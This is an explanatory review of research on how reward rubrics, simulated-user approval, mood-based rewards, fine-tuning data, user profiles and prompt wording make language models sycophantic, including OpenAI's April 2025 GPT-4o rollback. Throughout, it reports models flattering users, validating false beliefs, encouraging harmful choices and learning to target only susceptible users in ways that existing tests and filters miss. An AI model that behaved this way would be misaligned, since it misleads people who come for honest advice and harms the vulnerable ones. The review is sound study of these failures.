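Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so the size of the judge's preference can cancel out. If one reply scores 4 and the other seven score 3, the best reply has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it scored 5 and the others scored 1. A judge that slightly but consistently prefers agreement can therefore change the model as much as one that strongly prefers it.

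After 1,000 training steps, the researchers tested every model on about 3,300 messages written to invite agreement. Models trained on the 20 value rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. Models trained on the value rubrics had the higher rate in all 20 pairs, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The overall difference was 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training ended.

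A model trained with a neutral judge scored 37.89% on inappropriate agreement, and the value rubrics raised that score by only two points. About a third of the 2.95-point gap between the value and opposite rubrics came from the opposite rubrics making models less agreeable.

The researchers had also picked values that they expected to produce the effect. When they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, rubrics for self-expression and context-awareness increased inappropriate agreement, while those for realistic expectations and clinical precision reduced it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore present the main result as evidence of a possible mechanism, not as an estimate of how often it affects real assistants. The experiment also tested written instructions to an AI judge, not the human preference labels that came with the training prompts, which were never used.

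### Approval from simulated users

A thumbs-up button rewards whatever pleases the person in the conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from such a button. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. In each round, the newest version of the model talked to simulated users, received their ratings and trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

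Other language models played the users. In a setting modelled on therapy, they described a problem, said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, and gave good ratings to replies that supported the wish. The model had been through safety training and at first almost always responded well. Within a few rounds, it encouraged harmful choices and left out their consequences. In a second setting, undecided users asked for advice about a risky choice, and the model learned to steer them towards it because those who took the risk later rated the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this second setting unrealistic. They also found increases in problematic behaviour with the larger Gemma-2 models.

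The therapy-like result partly follows from the design, since every simulated user rewarded harmful support. The researchers therefore ran another version in which most users rewarded sound advice and a small minority rewarded encouragement. Background notes described the minority as dependent and easily convinced, and the others as independent. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It could also do this when the notes did not indicate that anyone was gullible, as long as some other detail distinguished the two groups.

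Good ratings from the independent 98% of users do not stop a model from learning a different response to dependent users, because it can vary its replies with the messages it receives. Training on paid annotators' ratings leaves less room for this because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply. It can learn what pleases annotators in general, but it cannot tailor a reply to one annotator's weakness.

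Such targeting is also hard to detect. Training on simulated approval often left scores on existing sycophancy tests unchanged, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding conventional safety data did little to stop the behaviour in the therapy-like setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The filter removed most of them in that setting, but the trained model still learned to give harmful encouragement from the borderline ones that remained.

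The simulated users show what training does with a certain kind of feedback, but not how many people would give it. Real participants in the live *Science* experiment showed a much milder preference for endorsement than the simulated users did, and they were discussing ordinary conflicts. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users could plausibly behave like the simulated ones, for example because they value validation or cannot foresee the consequences. The team did not train on real users' ratings, partly because exposing people to the resulting models might be unethical. The human evaluations by Wen and colleagues lend some support, since real people did approve more wrong answers after RLHF, but those people were judging school-style questions and code.

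### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Some developers deliberately train models to make users feel better. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated user's emotional state as the reward. DeepSeek-V3 played the user, who had a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply, it reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, received the final score divided by 100. Its instructions also told it to improve its "friend's mood" or bring the two of them closer.

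The best version's average score on a test of emotional support rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading commercial model. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user in a very bad mood fell from 76% to 9%. Mathematics and coding scores hardly changed, and the researchers found no sign that the model had succeeded simply by writing more.

The model's way of helping people did change, from strongly favouring practical solutions to strongly favouring empathy. Praise became much more common, and expressions of deep empathy increased about eightfold, while specific advice and analysis of the user's problem stayed rare. The little advice it gave improved the user's mood more than before, and an LLM judge rated its suggestions as better than the original model's. But the reward encouraged the model to comfort people much more than to advise them.

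Wang and colleagues call their reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in mood through set reasoning steps, but the reward measures how a simulated person feels, not whether the model told the truth. A user who read a partner's messages might feel much better after the model says they did nothing wrong. The simulator's scores reportedly correlate well with established measures of empathy, which supports using them to measure whether someone feels understood, but they are much weaker evidence of whether that person received good advice.

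By default, DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the final test, so the model may have learned what pleases DeepSeek-V3 in particular. The model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 when the simulated users were more demanding and reserved. Training with those harder users produced lower scores on both versions of the test. The model also became worse at offering solutions, probably because most conversations ended before it had gained enough trust to suggest any.

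A fixed reward also doesn't account for how someone may need sympathy at the start of a conversation and practical help later. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a reward with criteria that change from turn to turn. Adding it to RLVER raised scores on three tests of emotional support, as judged by three LLMs. The paper warns that the same flexibility could make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive, and recommends watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

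Those tests of emotional support do not measure factual reliability. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* examined it by training Qwen2.5-7B with a different empathy reward that also included terms for length and general quality. The model's score on CounselBench, a test of counselling replies, rose from 3.59 to 3.92, and its results in medicine and coding improved slightly. But it got worse at recalling facts and scored lower on a measure of "belief honesty", and the training did not correct its sycophancy. An AI judge rated accuracy as part of the reward, but it had no reference answer, so a plausible mistake could still earn a high score.

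## Other sources of the same behaviour: earlier training, user profiles and wording

Changing a reward can make a model more agreeable, but most models agree with people too readily even before they are rewarded for it. To measure how much preference training adds to this tendency, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. The companies behind the most widely used assistants don't publish these copies, so the evidence comes from smaller, open models.

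### Before and after preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three model families: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). Each began as a base model, then went through SFT and preference training using DPO or a closely related method. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning, and the final SmolLM3 blends two checkpoints.

Every checkpoint was scored on three tests, with all scores given as percentages. SycEval combines a mathematical or medical question with an argument for a wrong answer, which comes either before the question or after the model has replied. Its score is how often a correct answer becomes a wrong one. In the opinion test, users describe their views before asking about politics, philosophy or language research. A model that ignored those views would side with the user about half the time. The third score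 averages four of ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy.

| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
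| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

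The 92% figure sometimes understates the later stage's effect, because it counts agreement that was already in the base model as an effect of SFT. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and 7.2 of those points, more than a third, came from preference training. OLMo 3's largest increase on the same test, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

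### The results on advice

The ELEPHANT average leaves out several measures, including the one that preference training changed most. The next table shows the change in percentage points between SFT and the end of preference training. "Poster at fault" refers to Reddit posts where the community blamed the writer.

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General advice: validates the user | −4.5 | +5.6 | −3.7 |
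| General advice: avoids direct guidance | +0.3 | −1.3 | +4.2 |
| General advice: accepts the user's framing | +3.3 | −8.4 | −0.1 |
| Poster at fault: validates the poster | −9.7 | +13.6 | −4.5 |
| Poster at fault: avoids direct guidance | −3.9 | +18.1 | +15.7 |
| Poster at fault: accepts the poster's framing | +1.0 | −17.2 | −1.5 |
| Clears both sides of the same quarrel | −24.0 | +6.5 | +1.9 |

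SFT still had the larger effect overall, raising validation in general advice by 35 to 58 points. Many of the base models' replies were garbled, but the increase was 21 to 44 points even when the researchers counted only coherent replies.

Preference training nevertheless changed how all three models treated people who were in the wrong. SmolLM3 became less comforting and cleared them of blame in 54% of cases, down from 82%. Tülu 3 became much less direct with them. OLMo 3 became more comforting and less direct, but its replies also challenged their account more often. For example, OLMo 3 might give a user who had read a partner's messages a gentler, vaguer reply that was more likely to challenge the idea that suspicion justified it. Such a reply would be softer in tone but, in one respect, better in substance. However, OLMo 3 also became more likely to clear both sides when it had to give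 a bare verdict. SmolLM3's improvements in bare verdicts should be read with some caution, because unreadable verdicts counted as non-sycophantic. On posts where the writer was at fault, unreadable verdicts rose from 11% to 17%, too small a rise to explain the whole fall from 82% to 54%.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

The researchers also tried to trace the behaviour to particular data. They took 450 opinion questions and recorded a model's internal activations when its answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. The average difference gives a direction, v, inside the model. They then scored each training example x by how far it lay along that direction:

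s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v

Here a(x) is the model's average activation while it processes the example, and μ is the average activation over all the sampled training data. A positive score means the example activates the direction more than average.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and preference examples had similar average scores in most comparisons. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, counting repeats, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. The researchers conclude that most of a model's exposure to sycophancy probably comes from SFT.

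This evidence is only suggestive, as the researchers acknowledge, because they did not remove the high-scoring data and retrain the models. The examples also raise doubts about what the direction measures. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems, including one about a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report. That problem contains no flattery, so the direction may partly reflect cheerful or personal wording.

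Pushing the models' activations along the direction gave mixed results. On 20 open-ended prompts, it raised sycophancy by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 in OLMo 3. On two-option questions, it made SmolLM3 favour option A whether or not that option agreed with the user.

Counting examples is also a poor measure of influence, because preference training depends on the difference between the two replies in a pair. In all three families, the chosen replies lay further along the direction than the rejected ones, so by the study's own measure the preference pairs did push the models towards sycophancy.

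### Preference data without human preferences

The study suggests that human preferences may be less to blame than developers' choices of training data. But hardly any of the preference data used to train these models recorded a person's choice. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how OLMo 3's developers made its 260,000 pairs. For 125,000 of them, GPT-4.1 judged replies from a pool of models. For another 125,000, the developers simply treated a reply from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The rest were synthetic conversations. A GPT model also judged the replies in Tülu 3's pairs. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's collection, partly with replies from the same two Qwen models.

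The nine comparisons therefore test preference training as open developers now practise it, and cannot show what effect ratings from real users would have had. The researchers also used their sycophancy direction to score one set of human choices, based on Reddit votes, but did not train a model on them. The preferred comment scored higher in only about 52% of pairs.

Human preferences may also have influenced the models earlier and indirectly, through the SFT data. Companies' finished models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizable share of the SFT examples. The SFT data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 includes WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Even OLMo 3's "base" model had been trained on a text version of Tülu 3's SFT data. If raters' taste for reassurance shaped ChatGPT, a model that imitates ChatGPT could learn to reassure during SFT, and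 a comparison of checkpoints would then attribute that behaviour to SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that it cannot detect this. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, one on examples from preference-trained models and the other on examples written by people.

Blank and colleagues reached a different result with the same OLMo 3 checkpoints. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways without suggesting an alternative. OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly at the same stage.

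The increase came mainly from the pairs written by the two Qwen models. Qwen3-32B gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced a model that gave way 35% of the time, while swapping the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, produced a rate of 0.6%. The researchers also trained 15 models on pairs written by different models. Across these 15, ln(s_C/s_R) accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave way, where s_C is the rate for the model that wrote the chosen replies and s_R is the rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones.

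The chosen replies did not look sycophantic. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, that reply was chosen 10.6% of the time. DPO seems to have taught the model general differences between the two writers, including a habit that was not visible in individual replies. Imitating the chosen replies through SFT produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

Shapira and colleagues' theory starts from a preference for agreement. Here, preference training caused the behaviour without any rater favouring flattery. A developer labelled the stronger model's replies as better, and the student model also learned the stronger model's tendency to back down.

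### Deferring to a claim and giving up an answer

Why did preference training add 20 points in one test of OLMo 3 and 3.3 in another? Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer a likely explanation. They separate two things that a simple count of changed answers combines:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

The lead is how strongly the model initially favours its own answer over the suggested one, measured in log-odds. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push from the user's claim is at least as large as the lead. A model that is surer of its answers will therefore change them less often, even if it gives the user's claim the same weight.

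In tests of 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions, every base model already shifted its answers towards a claim placed in the prompt, and shifted them further when the claim was attributed to a professor rather than an unreliable source. But when a user objected to an answer without offering an alternative, base models mostly kept it. Every later checkpoint gave up its answer more often than its base model did, regardless of its confidence in the original answer.

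SycEval's overall score combines results from claims made before the question and objections made afterwards, all of which suggest a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues used only objections, and these suggested no alternative answer. A real increase in backing down could easily fail to show in the SycEval score, which was already 60% after SFT.

The pattern is less clear for moral judgements. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages. In one of their cases, someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model abandoned the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

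Most model lineages already yielded to opposing opinions before supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when its developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus, the effect stayed low until SFT. The effect typically changed by 11 points between the base and final models, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

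Later training had more influence on which questions a model gave way on under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict this for each finished model, first from how an earlier checkpoint answered without pressure, then by adding that checkpoint's pattern of giving way. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, adding the pattern after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for the pattern of a different model built on the same base.

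Some of that accuracy is unsurprising, since the preference-trained checkpoint is nearly the finished model. But in the standard OLMo 3 assistant, accuracy rose from 53% after SFT to 92% after preference training, so the model changed a good deal between those stages. An average score can stay level while a model becomes firmer about some moral questions and weaker about others, so it is not much help to someone who wants an honest opinion about a partner's messages.

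### What the assistant knows about the user

A trained model's behaviour also depends on the information it is given before it answers. Many assistants now store a profile of the user or draw on past conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus. They reused the test messages from their training experiment, each of which they had written for a particular fictional user. They counted a reply as inappropriate only if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

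Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect, so the extra text alone was not responsible.

Past conversations also affected the rate. About 32,000 tokens of chat involving a fictional user raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when the chat involved the wrong user. The same amount of conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered it by 1.45 points. When this technical conversation came between the matching profile and the message, the total increase shrank to 2.42 points.

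These figures measure how sensitive the models are to invented profiles, and real memories may be patchier or less relevant. Because each message was tailored to the person in the matching profile, the profile probably had an unusually strong effect. Still, a developer could remove this cause without retraining the model, by leaving the profile out when someone asks for a judgement of their own conduct.

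However, user profiles and training are compatible explanations, because a model must have learned to treat a description of the user as a reason to agree. Williams and colleagues used simulated users to show that training on approval can teach this. Their model learned to encourage only the users it could identify as susceptible.

### How the user puts the question

The user's wording can have a similar effect. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) tested nine open models on ELEPHANT's advice questions, Reddit posts whose writers had been blamed, and doubtful statements. They wrote each prompt in eight versions. One was neutral, and six others added confidence, doubt, distress, a request for reassurance, a claim that other people agreed, or an opposing view. The eighth added an instruction to judge independently.

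Although the facts of the situation stayed the same, requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often made the models more sycophantic, while presenting the opposing view or telling the models to be independent tended to make them less so. Distress is seldom a reason to change a reply's verdict on who was at fault, though it is a good reason to change the tone.

The researchers also gave each question a sensitivity score, the share of pairs of versions in which only one reply was sycophantic. If k of the eight replies are sycophantic, the score is k(8 − k)/28. It peaks at 0.57 when half of them are and falls to zero when all or none are, so a low score can mean that a model is sycophantic under nearly every wording. Some models were like this on open-ended advice, and rephrasing the question would not have helped much.

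Huang and colleagues did not emphasise an effect of confidence, though they cite other work linking expressed certainty to sycophancy. The results of the profile experiment are consistent with that link. Without any profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from those who seemed open to it.

In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 romantic relationship problems as statements, conditionals, questions and commands, then rewrote each version to presuppose that the user was right. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash gave short replies, and the researchers then asked, "Are you sure?" Grammatical form had no systematic effect, but what the user implied sometimes made a difference. For example, "Should I have read the messages?" and "Tell me whether I should have read the messages"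 would probably get similar advice, but "I had every right to read them" might get different advice.

The researchers scored GPT-5 Mini as accepting the user's framing in 68% of its first replies to the ordinary versions and 70% of those to the self-justifying ones. After the follow-up question, the figures were 67% and 95%. It challenged users in 22% of replies before the follow-up and 17% after. Gemini 3 Flash challenged them in 34% of replies both times, and how often it accepted their framing did not differ consistently between the two versions.

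The 95% figure is shaky. Claude 3 Haiku, the automated judge that Choi and colleagues selected for framing, found the opposite pattern in the same follow-up replies. Its ratings showed acceptance in 68% of the ordinary cases and 58% of the self-justifying ones. The replies were also no longer than about 100 tokens, so it may be hard to tell whether a model accepted a premise or had no room to question it.

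### How much blame preference data can bear

Preference data is not the only source of sycophancy. Base models already defer to claims in a prompt, supervised fine-tuning makes a model's advice much more validating, and rewording a prompt can change a finished model's answer.

Average scores in the three open model families show that preference training is not the main source of the behaviour there, but nobody has properly tested this for large commercial assistants trained on human ratings. Preference training may also be the main source of only some behaviours. In OLMo 3, it produced most of the model's tendency to abandon a correct factual answer, but little of its tendency to comfort people who ask for advice.

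There is good evidence that preference training can add to the behaviour, both from the comparisons of OLMo 3 checkpoints and from the experiments that changed the reward directly. How much it adds depends on who or what chose the preferred replies, which models wrote them, and what the model being trained had already learned to imitate.

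## Deployed systems: what user approval has rewarded in practice

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran the closest thing to a public test on a large commercial assistant when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It withdrew the update within days and explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one on 2 May.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

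The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had built it as usual, by testing many small changes separately and combining the promising ones. These included better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A change in weights alone could do this, even if no signal were new or faulty. In a made-up example, the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 points above a flattering one, while thumbs ratings score the flattering reply 0.5 points above the frank one. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the frank reply leads by 0.22 points. If the primary signal's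 weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.02 points, and training starts to favor it.

OpenAI tested the model before releasing it. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, but none of those used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

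OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up was tested partly on whether it earned them. Such a test can confirm that the training worked, but not that the responses deserved their ratings. Only the expert testers gave a warning, and OpenAI overruled them.

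The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

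### How far OpenAI's diagnosis goes

OpenAI is less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about what it changed, what its tests found and why it went ahead. Its "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part", and it says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Neither post reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy disappeared. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, as the experiments with user profiles would suggest, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

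The posts also describe the thumbs data differently. The first presents these ratings as a routine part of teaching models and blames the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The second says that the update introduced an additional signal based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had already used the ratings in some other way. In that case, the update gave them a larger or more direct role, but the posts do not say how much larger. The incident is strong evidence that user approval can fail to warn a developer about sycophancy, but weaker evidence that approval caused it.

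OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users. In its first post, it had promised to offer several default personalities and to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in training, but it didn't say how it would measure that satisfaction. OpenAI made these commitments within a week or so of the rollback, and they don't show whether the changes worked.

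### Conversations that could lead users astray

OpenAI did not publish the ratings behind its decision. The best public evidence about users' ratings of a commercial assistant comes from the 2026 study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic. They used three datasets that answer different questions:

| Data | Question |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 | How common is the problem? |
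| Over 500,000 interactions that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025 | Do users approve of it? |
| 360 synthetic prompts | Does a reward model favour it? |

The study is about disempowerment, which is broader than sycophancy. A person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Someone's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to have one of these effects. They rated the potential for each effect as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

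For beliefs, failing to correct a small factual error is rated mild, validating a questionable belief moderate, and confirming a delusion severe. The rating for value judgements rises as the user hands more moral decisions to the assistant, and the rating for actions rises as the user lets it make more decisions about what to do.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since mild and moderate ratings of the same conversation count as agreement.

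Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe kind, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations therefore greatly understates how often the problem occurs in personal advice.

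When Claude risked distorting beliefs, it most often did so through sycophantic validation. Unwarranted precision about things nobody could know came second, and outright invention was rare. These conversations were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Users tended to ask for confirmation and then build on it, and most of the conversations escalated.

The category for value judgements is less useful for studying accountable advice. An assistant gets the best rating if it helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. A reply telling someone that reading a partner's messages was a breach of trust imposes a judgement, so it could be rated lower than a noncommittal reply, particularly if the user regularly asked for moral verdicts. Only the category for beliefs comes close to measuring sycophancy.

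### What users gave a thumbs-up

In the second dataset, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average for all rated conversations. This held whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it does not arise simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding sessions.

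They then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. The thumbs-up rate was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or accepted a judgement that was not their own.

The researchers' explanation is that people misled about the facts often do not know it, while signs of the other two harms often include regret. The signs used to identify the harms probably exaggerate this contrast. A user who says "you've opened my eyes" gives evidence of a new belief and is likely to be pleased, while a user who regrets sending a message Claude drafted gives evidence of a harmful action and is likely to be annoyed. The classifier therefore partly sorted conversations by user satisfaction before anyone compared the ratings.

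Even so, the reversal suggests that it matters when users give their ratings. Someone who comes back to complain about a message has seen its effects, so their rating can reflect them, but most people never come back. In the sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found signs of harmful actions in only 0.018%, which they regard as a likely lower bound because a user may regret something later without telling Claude.

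The high thumbs-up rates do not show that users would have rejected better advice, because nobody saw an alternative reply. A person who liked being told that a colleague was plotting against them might have liked a kind, sceptical answer just as much. A rating also covers the whole conversation. In a fifty-message chat, the user may have given the thumbs-up for a well-written letter, long after the validation that drew the researchers' attention.

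Users also choose whether to leave a rating, and this alone can make thumbs-up rates differ between flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with conversations about relationships, whether or not the classifier flags them. If all users are equally likely to rate unflagged conversations, 70% of those ratings will be positive. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate flagged conversations, 82% of those ratings will be positive, even though users were equally satisfied with both kinds. Long conversations may add to this effect, since users who dislike an assistant's manner can leave early.

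Selection also makes the trend over time harder to interpret. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the study, and it rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The share also rose within the subjects where the problem was most common, so a shift towards personal topics cannot explain all of the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or fewer may have complained about plain failures as models improved, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

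### What a reward model did with such replies

User approval affects an assistant's behaviour only if training rewards the replies users approve of. The third dataset was used to test whether a reward model like those used to train Claude favoured disempowering replies.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant to confirm a claim or decide what the user should do. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one ten times under instructions that encouraged such replies. The researchers ranked the conversations by how often Haiku complied and selected 360 that were likely to draw out the behaviour.

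Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. The researchers applied best-of-N selection with three selectors. One was a standard reward model, about the size of Sonnet 4.5, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The other two served as limits. One always picked a disempowering reply if there was one, and the other always avoided them.

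Disempowering replies were about as common among the standard reward model's top choices, selected from as many as 32 drafts, as among the drafts in general. The two limiting selectors showed that selection could have raised or lowered the disempowering share.

Users approved of disempowering conversations more than average, but a reward model in the same company's training system neither strongly favoured such replies nor discouraged them. Training with that reward model would therefore leave whatever tendency the assistant already had, which is an important limit on what the thumbs-up rates can prove. OpenAI's account is compatible with this, since its raw ratings also seem to have favoured agreement more than its established reward signal did. But the two companies examined different behaviour, and neither has published a comparison of models trained with and without thumbs data.

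The flat average could also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found when they sorted factual questions by whether reward models favoured agreement. The definition of disempowerment matters here too, because the grader counted a direct answer to a request for moral judgement as disempowering, and a refusal or a question about the user's own values as better. A reward model might give low scores to both flattery and evasive answers, and the two effects could cancel out in this test.

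The grader was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to similar replies, or to two replies with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues therefore think the real effect may be smaller than the measured one. However, random labelling errors could also hide a preference. The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke the behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how training affects ordinary conversations on average.

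### What users notice for themselves

Thumbs ratings do not record what people thought they were approving. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how users describe sycophancy in their own words. They used 73 sycophancy-related search terms to collect 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's largest ChatGPT community, written between July and December 2025.

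Many users had noticed that replies began with stock phrases of praise. Others ran informal experiments, including one who proposed bad ideas for a start-up and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Some asked the same question from another person's point of view, compared the answer with another assistant's, or reworded a question and found that the answer changed. Researchers have used similar methods, such as presenting both sides of a quarrel.

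But people can only test advice this way if they suspect something is wrong with it. A user who read a partner's messages and sincerely believes that doing so was justified has no planted error to watch for. Forum complaints therefore probably over-represent obvious flattery relative to persuasive flattery.

The researchers estimated that about 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 10% expressed positive ones. They used a dictionary of emotional words, a method that can misread sarcasm or count distress about a user's life as dislike of the assistant. The posts themselves show that people disagreed strongly, but the estimate is not reliable enough to show that opinion was evenly split.

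Some people who valued the affirmation were dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One compared it to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's principle of unconditional positive regard, accepting a client without judgement. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing affirmation altogether would be a mistake. The posts are good evidence that some people felt helped, but they cannot show whether those people received good advice, or whether support with an occasional challenge would have helped them more.

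Other users described harms that appeared only later. One had gained confidence in a project from ChatGPT's encouragement, then lost all motivation after learning that it praised everyone. Others worried that constant validation encouraged people to cut off friends who disagreed with them. Some users switched to another assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. Users who left no longer supplied ratings, so later feedback would not include their objections.

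About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions for reducing sycophancy. Users also recommended asking neutral questions that did not reveal the answer they hoped for, which fits the experiments on wording. Some skipped the compliments, which avoids the irritating tone but doesn't help when the substance of the reply also favours the user.

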